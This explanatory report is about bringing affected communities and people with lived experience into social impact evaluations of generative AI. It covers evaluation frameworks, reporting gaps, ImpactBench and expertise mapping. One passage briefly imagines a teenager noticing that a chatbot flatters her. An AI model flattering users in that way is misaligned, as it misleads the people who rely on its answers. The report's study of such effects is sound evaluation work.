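# Involving Experiential Experts, Such as Affected Communities, in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI

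## What social impact evaluations are and who has designed them

Generative AI systems are computer programs, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A social impact evaluation is a systematic assessment of how such a system affects people, communities and society, rather than of how capable it is. Regulators use the results for oversight, and organisations consult them when choosing a system. Few of those organisations run their own tests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) that these organisations commonly rely on the results that developers report.

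*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a public set of tests for how chatbots affect the well-being of the people who talk to them. In one scenario, a student asks a chatbot whether to enrol in a design course or a programming course, and presses for an answer because the deadline is close. A capability test could check whether the chatbot gives correct facts about the two subjects, but not whether it helps her weigh her own interests or simply picks for her. The same exchange also affects people the student will never meet. Workers labelled the data that shaped the reply, and a data centre used power to produce it. The student might also have got a worse answer if she had written in a less common language.

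### A framework with two levels

In 2023 there was no official standard for which of these effects to evaluate, or how. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework to move towards one, and much of the later work starts from it. The paper defines social impact as the effect of a system on people and society over any span of time, but it concentrates on harms that are already documented or that follow directly from current methods. It gives little attention to benefits and more speculative dangers.

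The framework has two levels. A base-level evaluation covers the properties of a model and its components, such as training data, without reference to a particular use. Solaiman and colleagues list seven categories at this level, which the table applies to a chatbot.

| Base-level category | What an evaluator might check in a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Whether its text associates particular groups with demeaning traits |
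| Cultural values and sensitive content | Whether it produces hate speech or threats, and by whose norms |
| Disparate performance | Whether its answers get worse in some languages or dialects, or for some groups |
| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | Power consumption, hardware and emissions, in training and in use |
| Privacy and data protection | Whether a prompt can draw phone numbers, addresses or medical records out of it |
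| Financial costs | The cost of training, hosting and use, including higher bills for languages that the software splits into more pieces |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, conditions and psychological support for the people who label data and review disturbing material |

A people-and-society-level evaluation covers effects that depend on how and where people use the system. It has five categories:

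- Trustworthiness and autonomy takes in trust in the media, overreliance on what a system produces, and personal privacy and sense of self.
- Inequality, marginalisation and violence includes the erasure of communities, for instance when a content filter suppresses the words a group uses about itself.
- Concentration of authority covers surveillance and military use, and also the spread of one culture's norms through a product sold worldwide.
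- Labour and creativity covers jobs and intellectual property.
- Ecosystem and environment covers the gap between those who can afford to build such systems and those who cannot, along with effects on the planet.

Several topics are evaluated at both levels. For privacy, an evaluator at the base level might count how many passages of training data a model will reproduce. At the level of people and society, the evaluator would ask whether the leak made someone lose an opportunity or damaged their reputation, harms that Solaiman and colleagues concede are hard to enumerate. It is also not always clear which level a topic belongs to. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that bias depends on context, but they treat it as a base-level matter because skewed associations in a model are still a useful warning.

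The two levels require different knowledge. An engineer can measure how much a model memorises without meeting anyone whose data it holds. But whether disclosing a fact would do harm depends on who sees it and how they interpret it, which is why Solaiman and colleagues want marginalised groups to help define privacy. They also report fewer general methods and only limited case studies for the people and society level, so the level that depends more on knowledge of people's lives is less developed.

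### Who drew up the categories

Solaiman and colleagues built the framework in stages. They first convened thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government for two workshops. In the first, participants discussed how each type of generative system (text, image, video, audio and combinations of these) might affect society, and agreed on a way to categorize the impacts. In the second, they reviewed past approaches and metrics and considered which categories were feasible to evaluate. A session at FAccT 2023, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, brought in thirty more researchers. Over a year, thirty researchers reviewed the literature for each category. The author list includes staff of Hugging Face, OpenAI and Microsoft Research, academics from a dozen or more universities, and a few independent researchers. Oxford University Press published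 a handbook chapter from the project, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues' *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, in December 2025.

That group is broad by the standards of technical work, but Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, count nearly sixty domain experts in it and no experiential experts. Domain experts have training or professional standing in a field, while experiential experts know a situation because they live in it. Kahn and Kohli suspect that this gap affected the list of categories. They suggest that people in low- and middle-income countries might have broadened the existing categories or added new ones, for example on how AI changes relations within a family or village.

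The suggestion is plausible, though nobody has rerun the workshops with different participants to see what would change. The count is also uncertain, because Solaiman and colleagues describe their participants by sector, not by life experience. Some of the sixty may well have had relevant first-hand experience, such as speaking a language that models handle badly, but nothing in the published method indicates that anyone was included for that reason. Solaiman and colleagues recognize the problem, warning that evaluations of cultural values can end up reflecting only the values of whoever contributed. They close by recommending meaningful consultation with all relevant stakeholders throughout development, evaluation and deployment.

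### Who carries out evaluations now

First-party evaluations are done by the system's developer, and third-party evaluations by someone independent of the developer. Reuel and colleagues, including Solaiman and Talat, checked how fully each kind of evaluator reports on the seven base-level categories. They read 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context). First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

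Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling. The researchers scored every developer report on all seven categories, including any it didn't address, but found third-party work by searching for evaluations in each category, so the third-party sources in the sample had usually evaluated something. The scores also measure detail, not soundness. Still, only about 8% of first-party reports covered data and content moderation labour, and outsiders could do little to fill this gap because developers hold the information. One interviewee from a non-profit developer called for ways for non-technical people to "translate their experiences" into this area.

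Evaluations conducted independently of the developer do not necessarily involve experiential experts. The third-party sources in the study were mostly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, which researchers produced. Reuel and colleagues warn that evaluators who work without meaningful input from affected communities may measure their own assumptions. For example, a bias test with only two genders excludes non-binary people from its results. The study does not cover people-and-society-level evaluations because these depend on deployment.

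ImpactBench is a more recent example. Its designers, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, identify a gap in current practice: domain experts and affected communities have few shared ways to shape what an evaluation measures. They address this with an open submission process. The suite now has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, and each metric describes a behaviour that a chatbot should show or avoid. One language model plays a teenager or an adult in conversation with the chatbot under test, and another judges the transcript. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

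The meaning of those percentages depends on who decided which behaviours were desirable. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues invite affected communities to propose metrics and say that contributors need no technical expertise. But they sent their open call mainly to known domain experts, researchers and organisations, and the submission form requires at least one written prompt for the judging model and a justification that cites empirical research. A teenager who has noticed that a chatbot flatters her would struggle to complete it. Human experts checked a sample of the automated verdicts, and the majority agreed with the judging model in 83.3% of cases. This is evidence that the model applies the criteria much as experts would, but it doesn't show whether teenagers would have chosen the same criteria.

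### Experts, users, stakeholders and affected communities

Labels in this field overlap, and writers do not always use them in the same way. Kahn and Kohli define a domain expert as someone with training or professionalisation in a domain such as data science, legal studies or history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term more narrowly. *Appendix A* of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST is now revising, lists the people involved with AI systems. It describes domain experts as practitioners or scholars who know the sector or setting where a system is in use. A teacher would be a domain expert on a homework chatbot in both senses. The engineer who trained the chatbot would be one only in Kahn and Kohli's sense, because NIST places machine learning specialists under development. This report uses the broader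 sense from here on.

Kahn and Kohli take their definition of experiential experts from a 2019 paper on technology policy by Young, Magassa and Friedman. It covers "people who are living the experience" and those closely associated with them. The second group includes the father of a teenager who confides in a chatbot, even if he has never used it himself.

Kahn and Kohli then widen the term to include knowledge of culture, of how organisations work and of local values. A long-serving clerk who knows how decisions are really made in a benefits office would then qualify, even if no AI system has ever harmed her. The wider definition brings in useful people but is less precise, since an anthropologist may know from training the same culture that a resident knows from living in it. The two kinds of expert differ in how they acquired their knowledge, and one person can be both.

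A user is someone who interacts with the system. Experiential experts need not be users, and Kahn and Kohli explicitly include people who have chosen not to use a technology and people who cannot. An affected community is a group whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it. NIST likewise counts people affected only indirectly, through decisions based on a system's output. A stakeholder is a person or group with something at stake in a system, which here depends on their role rather than their knowledge.

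A hydrologist who lives beside a data centre and drafts her reports with a chatbot that runs there is a user, a member of an affected community and a stakeholder. She can answer as a domain expert when an evaluator asks how much water the cooling system takes from the river, and as an experiential expert when the evaluator asks how the noise affects a household at night. Her retired neighbour, who has never used a chatbot, is also an experiential expert on the noise. Her landlord, who lives in another city, is a stakeholder because he has money at stake, but he can contribute little on either question. An evaluator who invites people by role alone could therefore gather many stakeholders but no one who knows what the noise is like at night.

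### Kahn and Kohli's proposal

The idea of organising an evaluation around such questions of knowledge comes from Kahn and Kohli's short paper. They presented it as a poster at a workshop on evaluating evaluations, part of the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference, according to EvalEval's *Accepted Papers*. The format explains its brevity, since EvalEval's *Call for Tiny Papers* capped submissions at two pages. The main text argues that each category of social impact probably needs its own combination of experts, on the view that experience is a form of expertise and deserves equal dignity. An appendix sets out a process in five steps:

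1. Identify which domain and experiential experts, and which kinds of expertise, the evaluation already includes.
2. Identify the important ones that are missing, by comparing what the evaluation needs with what it has.
3. Make a deliberate effort to obtain input from the missing experts, with a method that suits them.
4. Ask each expert about the topics on which their particular knowledge bears.
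5. Integrate the answers, including those that conflict.

Kahn and Kohli list the steps in order but say that in practice they moved back and forth between them. They derived the process from their research on data privacy in rural Togo, which did not concern generative AI, and they offer it as "the start of a conversation" rather than as best practice. The paper reports no trial of the five steps on a generative AI system. It also leaves open how many experts of each type are enough, how to settle disagreements between them, and who gets to decide.

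## Why lived experience might count as expertise

Kahn and Kohli's five steps assume that people who live in a situation know things that an evaluation needs. The argument for that assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some effects of an AI system depend on local context.
2. People who live in that context know things about it that outsiders lack.
3. An evaluation without that knowledge measures the wrong things.
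4. So an evaluation of those effects needs those people.

The first premise is modest, since the harm from a leaked fact, for example, depends on who learns it. Kahn and Kohli found that specialists writing about mobile phone data worried about surveillance, consent and re-identification (working out who someone is from supposedly anonymous records). Villagers in Togo worried about what their spouses and neighbours might learn. A test for re-identification would not capture that worry, because the neighbours already know who everyone is.

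### What people learn by living with a problem

The second premise needs more support, because experiencing something, such as a viral infection, often teaches a person little about how it works.

Feminist philosophers, including Sandra Harding in *The Science Question in Feminism* (1986), developed standpoint theory, one account of what people can learn from experience. De Canson, in *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science* (2025), illustrates it with a case from biology. Scientists who thought of women as passive assumed that the egg plays no active part in fertilisation, so they studied the sperm and got the process wrong. Women absorb such ideas too, but they may sense that the ideas do not fit their own lives. They can work out what is wrong by comparing experiences in a political movement. Feminist biologists who had done this recognised the error about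 the egg. A standpoint is something a group achieves together, so being a woman is not enough to have one.

De Canson thinks that this account explains too little, because many scientific errors do not come from prejudice. In early trials of HIV drugs, researchers followed a rule borrowed from other fields and required participants to stop all other medication so that the data would be "pure". People with AIDS knew that they were dying of opportunistic diseases, the infections and cancers that take hold once the immune system fails, and that patients outside the trials relied on medicines against those infections. The rule therefore endangered participants and produced results that did not apply to the patients who would eventually take the drug. The researchers resisted this criticism at first and later changed their practice.

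According to de Canson, people can catch such an error only if they understand how the research works and can compare it with their own knowledge of the disease. Patients without an effective treatment have good reason to study trial methods, and they teach each other. They also pool their experiences, so the group learns which symptoms nearly everyone has and which are rare. De Canson calls this "extitutional science," in which people outside research institutions try to correct errors made inside them.

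Lived experience can also be a source of expertise outside medicine. In Diamond, a Black community beside a Shell plant in Louisiana, regulators monitored only long-term concentrations of toxic chemicals because they assumed brief spikes did not affect health. Residents connected the spikes with shortness of breath and irritated eyes, and began to measure the air themselves.

The model only partly applies to AI. De Canson's patients could study the trials because scientists are expected to share their methods. AI developers disclose much less, as their reports' low scores in Reuel and colleagues' study indicate. A tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to screen applications may not know it exists. People affected by AI may therefore know that something is wrong but be unable to say which part of an evaluation missed it.

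People in affected communities may know how an institution works in practice. *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* recommends comparing AI tools with the health system as it actually functions rather than with an ideal one. A patient who has waited four months for a referral can tell an evaluator that "see a specialist this week" is useless advice, even if it is medically sound.

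### Whether evaluations measure the wrong things

The third premise concerns measurement, and trials for Long COVID and myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME) show how local knowledge bears on it. Many of these trials judge a treatment by how much it reduces fatigue. Patients object that fatigue limits them less than the threat of post-exertional malaise, a collapse that follows exertion, often after a delay, and can leave them permanently worse. A patient who avoids it by hardly moving might report the same fatigue before and after a treatment that lets her walk to the shops. Sick and healthy researchers therefore used feedback from thousands of patients to build FUNCAP, a questionnaire that asks about the consequences of particular activities. De Canson argues only that trials with fatigue scales may overlook treatments that work, not that they have done so.

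Some evaluations, such as tests of how much text a model memorises, can be good without local knowledge. The safer claim is that an evaluation without it risks measuring the wrong thing, and that its designers will have trouble noticing. Inviting people late does not help either. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), a proposal for putting the experience of minoritized communities first in AI design, points out that participation typically starts after others have set the success criteria.

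Matias and Price (2025) defend something close to the third premise in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Price had met many scientists who thought involving affected communities was ethically right but feared it would degrade the science. She and Matias argue that involvement can improve the science at five stages of a quantitative evaluation.

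The first is equipoise. In medicine the word means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), which summarises the paper, gives it a wider sense: people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. One of Matias and Price's examples is the algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney in the United States, which took ten years to rewrite. In February 2007 hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors met at a Dallas hotel to discuss it, according to a talk published by the research institute Data & Society. They were considering a proposal to maximise the total years of life gained, as Tech Policy Press' *Voices in the Code* recounts. Such a rule tends to favour younger patients, and statisticians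 who can estimate the years gained cannot settle whether maximising them is the right goal.

The most detailed example concerns measurement. For years the Chicago Police Department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers. In 2020, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local non-profit, a judge made the department release the full text. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price describes how hundreds of volunteers met in reading groups and sorted complaints by hand, and data specialists trained a machine learning model on their labels to sort the rest. The police summaries had played down many complaints. Incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in the summaries as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search. The volunteers also noticed how many people complained that the police had not responded to missing persons reports,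 which led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize. The project used AI to examine police records rather than examining AI itself, and the volunteers were members of the public who had not necessarily filed complaints themselves.

At the explanation stage, people help researchers work out why a system behaves as it does. Matias and Price cite a field experiment on the discussion site Reddit, in which participants helped test hypotheses. The experiment produced a theory of how fact-checking by users changes how a recommendation algorithm behaves. This effect depends on what users do, so an engineer who studied only the code would not find it.

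Inference concerns the conclusions that evaluators draw from their data. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families in a Pennsylvania county for the child welfare service. Its original evaluation relied on a measure called AUC, the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen high-risk family above a randomly chosen low-risk one. When HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed the tool, they found a bias against Black families that did not show up in the AUC. For example, suppose that a tool ranks a pair correctly 90% of the time when the high-risk family is Black and the low-risk family is white, but only 60% of the time when the high-risk family is white and the low-risk family is Black. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the average is 75%, the same as for a tool that ranks each kind correctly 75% of the time, even though the first tool scores Black families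 too high. A statistician can do this calculation alone, but families who believe the tool has wrongly flagged them can supply the reason to do it.

The last stage is interpretation, where affected people help decide what the findings mean. By debriefing with the community after a study, researchers can learn, for example, that the platform changed halfway through, or that another influence they had not recorded could explain the result.

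Matias and Price also take up four common concerns about participation: that its findings do not generalise, that participants are subjective, that their data are unreliable, and that the work is impractical. They answer from the literature on participatory science and from their cases. The Chicago project shows how far such answers can go:

- **Generality.** The model extended the volunteers' categories to complaints that they had never read, but the findings still describe only Chicago.
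- **Subjectivity.** The police summaries were interpretations too. Once the full text was public, outsiders could check either version against it.
- **Reliability.** Several volunteers can label the same complaint, and researchers can measure how often they agree. Price's account gives no such figure.
- **Cost.** Hundreds of volunteers take a lot of organising. Matias and Price accept that asking the public for data raises concerns about consent and labour, but hold that people who find the work meaningful can supply robust data.

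Price concludes that "the data are clear" and that participation improves the science of AI. The examples support a more modest claim, that participants sometimes notice errors that specialists have missed. None of the five compares the same evaluation with and without public involvement, and none evaluates a generative system. Several come from Matias and Price's own projects, which they would probably not have chosen as examples if participation had not helped. More cases may follow. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026) reports that over a hundred people contacted Matias and Price about the paper and that a network for such projects now meets monthly.

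### From needing the knowledge to needing the people

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because they establish only that an evaluation needs certain knowledge, which evaluators might get in other ways. Now that Kahn and Kohli have published the villagers' privacy concerns, the evaluator of a similar programme can read about them. Evaluators might also learn of such concerns from an anthropologist or a file of old complaints.

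Some researchers have begun to use simulated people as a cheaper substitute for people with lived experience. A platform called Panelyze, for example, generates artificial patients for research teams to hold discussions with. In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, three patient-involvement professionals and a member of the public object that the output can be distorted and that the training data may not represent the people in question. When the system being evaluated is itself an AI, the simulation may also have the same blind spot as that system, because a language model that has not learned a community's concerns will leave them out when it plays a member of that community. ImpactBench runs this risk because it uses a language model to play teenagers.

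Evaluators need to consult affected people directly when nobody has recorded what those people know, or when the record is out of date. Both are likely with generative AI, because the products change every few months and people keep finding new uses for them.

### The aeroplane analogy

An evaluation that needs many people can ask each group only about what it knows. Kahn and Kohli illustrate this division of labour with an aeroplane. Structural engineers make sure that it can bear the loads it will meet, aerodynamicists make it efficient, and passengers, as the experiential experts, say whether it is comfortable.

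The analogy is a useful warning against asking people questions they cannot answer. But comfort is an unusually easy case, because it has little to do with the plane's structure and a passenger can hardly be wrong that her seat hurts. Harms from AI do not divide so neatly into topics for engineers and topics for passengers. The dispute over HIV trials was about research design, which the analogy would seem to leave to the engineers, and the patients were right. The residents of Diamond made a claim about the causes of illness, which could have been wrong. The analogy also leaves out people who live under the flight path and never board the plane, although Kahn and Kohli's definition of experiential experts includes non-users.

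Patients can help decide how a medical AI tool is structured, as well as what would make them comfortable with it. In *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) gave eleven people with heart failure online preparation and then a two-day workshop on a tool meant to help doctors predict cardiovascular risk, for instance when deciding whether a patient could safely leave the emergency department. The participants worked in two separate groups and arrived at similar designs. Both groups wanted the tool to be for patients instead of clinicians, to use information about the whole person, and to withhold any prediction it could not make reliably. The workshop was built around principles for trustworthy AI, which may partly explain why the groups agreed, and it did not test whether their design would predict risk any better.

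The only part of the analogy that still holds is the advice to match questions to people's knowledge. Evaluators should be slower to assume that they know in advance which questions people can answer. For example, an engineer who asks passengers only about comfort will not learn from them that the wing is rattling.

### Objections to calling it expertise

One objection is that experience is not tested knowledge. People misread their own lives, and some people with first-hand experience of HIV have denied that it causes AIDS. De Canson replies that the knowledge worth trusting comes from groups that compare many experiences and engage closely with the science, which the denialists mostly did not do. This is a good reason to distrust an isolated anecdote, but it is less help in deciding which groups meet the standard. De Canson wants such groups to review papers and grant applications, and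 would let editors and funders learn by trial and error which groups qualify. But those editors and funders belong to the same institutions that resisted the criticism.

The problem is easier for an evaluator, who can treat a report of harm as a hypothesis. The residents of Diamond measured the air rather than asking anyone to take the danger of pollution spikes on trust. If parents say that a chatbot makes their children secretive, an evaluator can look for that effect without first deciding whether the parents are experts. Rating experiments can test the separate question of whether experience makes people better judges of a system's output.

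A related worry is that affected people want a particular result. De Canson answers that patients and medical researchers share the goal of ending the disease. With AI, people's interests are often less aligned. Residents who want a data centre closed have a reason to stress the noise, and its owner has a reason to play it down. An evaluator should take both motives into account.

One person also cannot speak for a group. The people scientists listen to tend to be the less marginalised members of their community. Some members of ACT UP New York, the AIDS activist group, complained that the members who dealt with scientists neglected women, people of colour and drug users. De Canson again proposes relying on collective knowledge and giving no special standing to people who fail to represent it. But many people affected by generative AI, such as teenagers who confide in chatbots, have no organisation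 that pools their experiences. An evaluator would have to do this by talking to enough of them to distinguish common experiences from rare ones, and could not treat one teenager on an advisory board as a substitute.

De Canson reports that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans called "lay expertise" an oxymoron, because they use "lay" to mean non-expert, and proposed "experience-based expert" instead. They distinguish experience-based expertise from interactional expertise, which is roughly the ability to hold a conversation with scientists on their own terms. Some AIDS activists acquired both. The term "experience-based expert" applies only to people who know something in particular, whereas Kahn and Kohli's definition could cover almost anyone, since everyone is living some experience.

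If everyone is an expert, the word helps an evaluator choose whom to ask only once the evaluator has named the question. A night-shift nurse is an expert on what happens when a hospital chatbot gives wrong advice, but not on why the chatbot gave it. De Canson sets a similar limit, arguing that criticism based on collective experience should carry special weight, while the same people's comments on virology should be judged only on their merits. The limit also applies to domain experts, so a machine learning engineer has no special authority on what counts as an insult in Lagos.

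### Knowledge and the right to be heard

People may also have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, whatever they know, just as voters don't have to pass a test of expertise. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* makes this kind of case, warning that AI governance will lack legitimacy, and may provoke a backlash, unless affected people help to shape it.

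Writers on participation often conflate the claim that communities have special knowledge with the claim that they should have authority. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, on evaluating AI in healthcare, describes communities as having irreplaceable knowledge of benefit and harm, and calls for them to hold real decision-making authority over evaluation criteria and deployment. But having this knowledge does not by itself justify having the authority, just as being the only witness to an accident does not entitle someone to decide the verdict. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a similar tension in participatory AI between using participation to refine a system and using it to give communities more power.

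*Experimental Publics*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the public's role in evaluating generative AI, traces the disagreement to two American writers of the early twentieth century. Walter Lippmann thought ordinary citizens could not responsibly interpret the new mass media, and he favoured government by experts. John Dewey thought people could organise around the problems that affected them, and that a democracy should keep testing its policies against their experience.

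The claim that affected people have useful knowledge and the claim that they have a right to a say have different consequences for an evaluator. If ten residents near a data centre describe the same noise at night, an eleventh will probably add little to what the evaluator knows, but she has as much right to object as the first. Even if a simulated panel did reproduce what patients know, using it would not count as consulting them. If experiments showed that people with direct experience judged a system no better than anyone else, there would be less reason to treat them as experts on that task, but they would still have a claim to a say in whether to use the system.

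## Mapping the expertise present and finding what is missing

Kahn and Kohli's first two steps amount to drawing an expertise map. A spreadsheet is enough for this, with a row for each question in the evaluation and columns for whose knowledge it needs, which of those people are already taking part, and what knowledge is still missing.

The questions have to be narrow enough to show who is needed to answer them. Answering "How much electricity did training use?" requires someone who can read the meters, but answering "What does this model do to the environment?" requires so many people that the question doesn't help in choosing them.

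The knowledge column should describe what people know, because a job title is a poor guide to it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework for describing the people who need to understand machine learning systems, likewise records a person's knowledge together with the context it comes from. On a map for a hospital chatbot, "has used it on night shifts" is more useful than "nurse".

It also helps to note whether the knowledge is written down. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) separates explicit knowledge, such as policies and formal requirements, from tacit knowledge, such as informal workarounds and the effects of time pressure. A language model can summarise the documents and suggest topics for discussion, but learning about the workarounds usually means talking to the people who use them.

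### Recording who is taking part

Kahn and Kohli suggest filling in the column of people either through a literature review or from a log that the evaluator keeps. They used a review for a case in Togo, where the government had used mobile phone metadata (records of calls, not their content) and machine learning to decide who would receive cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Specialists in privacy and development had written most of the literature on the privacy risks of such data. People in rural Togo were absent from it, as were many others who were not needed to answer the question. Kahn and Kohli thought the villagers' absence mattered because the programme used their data and because privacy norms differ between cultures.

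A review suits an evaluation that already exists, such as a benchmark that a team wants to reuse. Its result depends heavily on where the reviewer looks. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, searched three academic databases and found essentially no peer-reviewed noise measurements from any named hyperscale data centre in the United States. They found residents' accounts and meter readings by also searching council records, lawsuits and news archives. A reviewer who searched only the academic databases might have concluded that nobody knew anything about the noise.

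For a new evaluation, it is more reliable to keep a log of who proposes each question, sets each threshold and interprets each result, and what knowledge they draw on. A list of attendees would not show this, since a person can attend a workshop without influencing the evaluation. The evaluator also has to ask contributors about their relevant experience rather than infer it from their employers, as readers of Solaiman and colleagues' list of sectors must.

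Some contributors will not want their disability or immigration status in a public document. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a template for reporting the circumstances of an AI evaluation, suggests anonymising and aggregating information about evaluators' backgrounds. A log could do the same, for example by stating that three of eight reviewers use a screen reader every day.

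### A worked example: the environmental costs of a model

Kahn and Kohli name four kinds of people whose knowledge an evaluation of environmental costs might need: people trained to calculate carbon emissions, people who live near large infrastructure, people with historical expertise in how infrastructure changes a place, and people who represent non-human interests in design. The table below places these people in an imagined evaluation with a team of two machine learning engineers and a hydrologist, and adds some specialists who would have to work alongside them.

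| Question | Knowledge it needs | Taking part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much carbon do training and use emit? | Carbon accountants; staff who can read the data centre's meters | Two engineers, who can estimate power use from the hardware and running time | A carbon accountant and the meter readings |
| What is it like to live beside the data centre? | Neighbours; an acoustician who can measure what they describe | Nobody | Both |
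| How has the data centre changed the area? | Historians; long-standing residents | Nobody | Both |
| What happens to the river and the life in it? | Hydrologists; ecologists; people who speak for non-human interests | A hydrologist | An ecologist and someone to speak for the wildlife |

Disputes over data centre noise show why the second question needs two kinds of expert. Noise limits commonly use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low frequencies. Bray and Dominici found that complaints concerned a continuous tone in every case where the record described the noise's pitch, and that the tone was low in all but one. A data centre can therefore comply with an A-weighted limit while producing the hum that residents describe, and an engineer relying only on that measure might report no problem. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents of a subdivision beside Amazon's data centres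 documented persistent tones near 140 hertz, and the county moved towards criteria that take better account of low frequencies.

But most of the residents' measurements came from consumer sound meters with unknown settings, and Bray and Dominici treat them as signs of a real problem rather than as definitive values. Near Williston, North Dakota, a data centre operator disputed residents' readings because nobody had calibrated the meters. Acoustics consultants who analysed broadcast audio from the site found a strong tone at 118 hertz. A fan's tone in hertz equals its number of blades times its revolutions per minute, divided by 60, so a six-bladed fan turning at 1,180 revolutions per minute would produce this tone. The consultants could therefore work out what was probably making the hum that residents reported.

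An opinion poll would not fill the gap. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of what Reddit users write about data centres, cites a 2025 survey in which 45% of respondents expected data centres to have a positive impact on their community and 19% expected negative consequences. Those figures show the balance of opinion but not what residents experience, such as the noise in their bedrooms at night. The paper also describes an attempt to use language models as stand-ins for residents. The models' answers covered much the same topics as real surveys but varied significantly with the model and the region.

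The evaluator may also be unable to find the people who live near a data centre. According to interviews by Reuel and colleagues, some companies that rent out computing power will not disclose even the zip code of their data centres. The evaluator then knows that these residents' expertise is missing but cannot fill the gap without the developer's help.

### How a list of stakeholders would differ

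Value sensitive design, an established approach to building human values into technology, starts from stakeholders instead. These include direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Kahn and Kohli apply this approach to the same evaluation and identify environmental advocates, people in areas that climate change hits especially hard, people who live near data centres, and non-human stakeholders such as rivers, oceans and animals.

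Only the neighbours appear in the same form on both the stakeholder list and the expertise map. Carbon accountants and historians are on the map but not the stakeholder list because they have nothing particular at stake. A river has a stake but cannot answer questions, so the map includes people who speak for it. A farmer in a delta that floods more each year is plainly a stakeholder, but she is not on the map because none of its four questions requires her knowledge.

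The farmer's absence exposes a weakness in the map. Because the map starts from the evaluation's questions, it cannot reveal people who would have asked different ones. An evaluator can guard against this by going through a stakeholder list and considering what each group would want to know or, better, asking them. The farmer might ask whether the people harmed by the emissions benefit from the model, and that question would become a fifth row. Kahn and Kohli regard the two approaches as complementary.

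But a stakeholder list can grow without limit. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the question of whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system that is open to the public. Software can lengthen the list further. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model takes on one stakeholder's role, names others who affect the system or are affected by it, and then does the same from each new role. This is a quick way to find groups a team has forgotten, but it produces roles such as "parent" without establishing what parents know.

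### What published evaluations reveal

Anyone mapping the expertise behind existing evaluations will probably begin with published reports. Reuel and colleagues' review indicates how little that may yield. Besides scoring reports for detail, they counted the developer reports that contained nothing at all on a category:

| Category | Developer reports with nothing on it (of 186) | Share |
|---|---|---|
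| Environmental costs | 109 | 59% |
| Privacy and data protection | 154 | 83% |
| Data and content moderation labour | 171 | 92% |

For most models, then, the developer's own report doesn't include an answer even to the carbon question in the worked example. Environmental reporting has fallen sharply since the autumn of 2023. One interviewee at a company explained that "the environment has become a touchy subject".

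Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of moderation labour. The workers know what they earn and how the material affects them, but few people in the industry have asked them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, describes early studies in which AI practitioners handed annotation to outside vendors and overlooked the annotators' skills and knowledge of context. Reuel and colleagues may also have found no evaluations partly because their search accepted only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards as third-party sources. A moderator's testimony to a court or a journalist would not have counted, although Bray and Dominici relied on the same sort of material for data centre noise.

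Reuel and colleagues' scores are a limited guide to missing expertise because they measure what a report contains, not who took part in the evaluation. A report earns full marks for environmental costs if it gives concrete values, explains their context and shows how the developer derived them. Meta's reports averaged 2.75 out of 3 in this category, but that score does not show whether anyone at Meta spoke to people living near a data centre. A developer that had consulted those people at length but published nothing would score 0.

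The scores also leave out the people-and-society level, so they cannot show whether evaluators at that level involve experiential experts more often.

The same mapping can be applied to the study's ten interviews. Seven interviewees worked at companies or non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States and the others in Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Reuel and colleagues found them through professional contacts and chose them for their experience with evaluations, which suited the question of why developers report so little. Nobody took part as a data labeller or a resident, so the interviews cannot show what those groups would want an evaluation to report.

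*Audit Cards* comes closer to recording who took part. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, a category that includes track record and social position. These entries concern the evaluators rather than the people they consulted. An evaluator could add a line to the template for each group that contributed, listing the questions it helped to answer.

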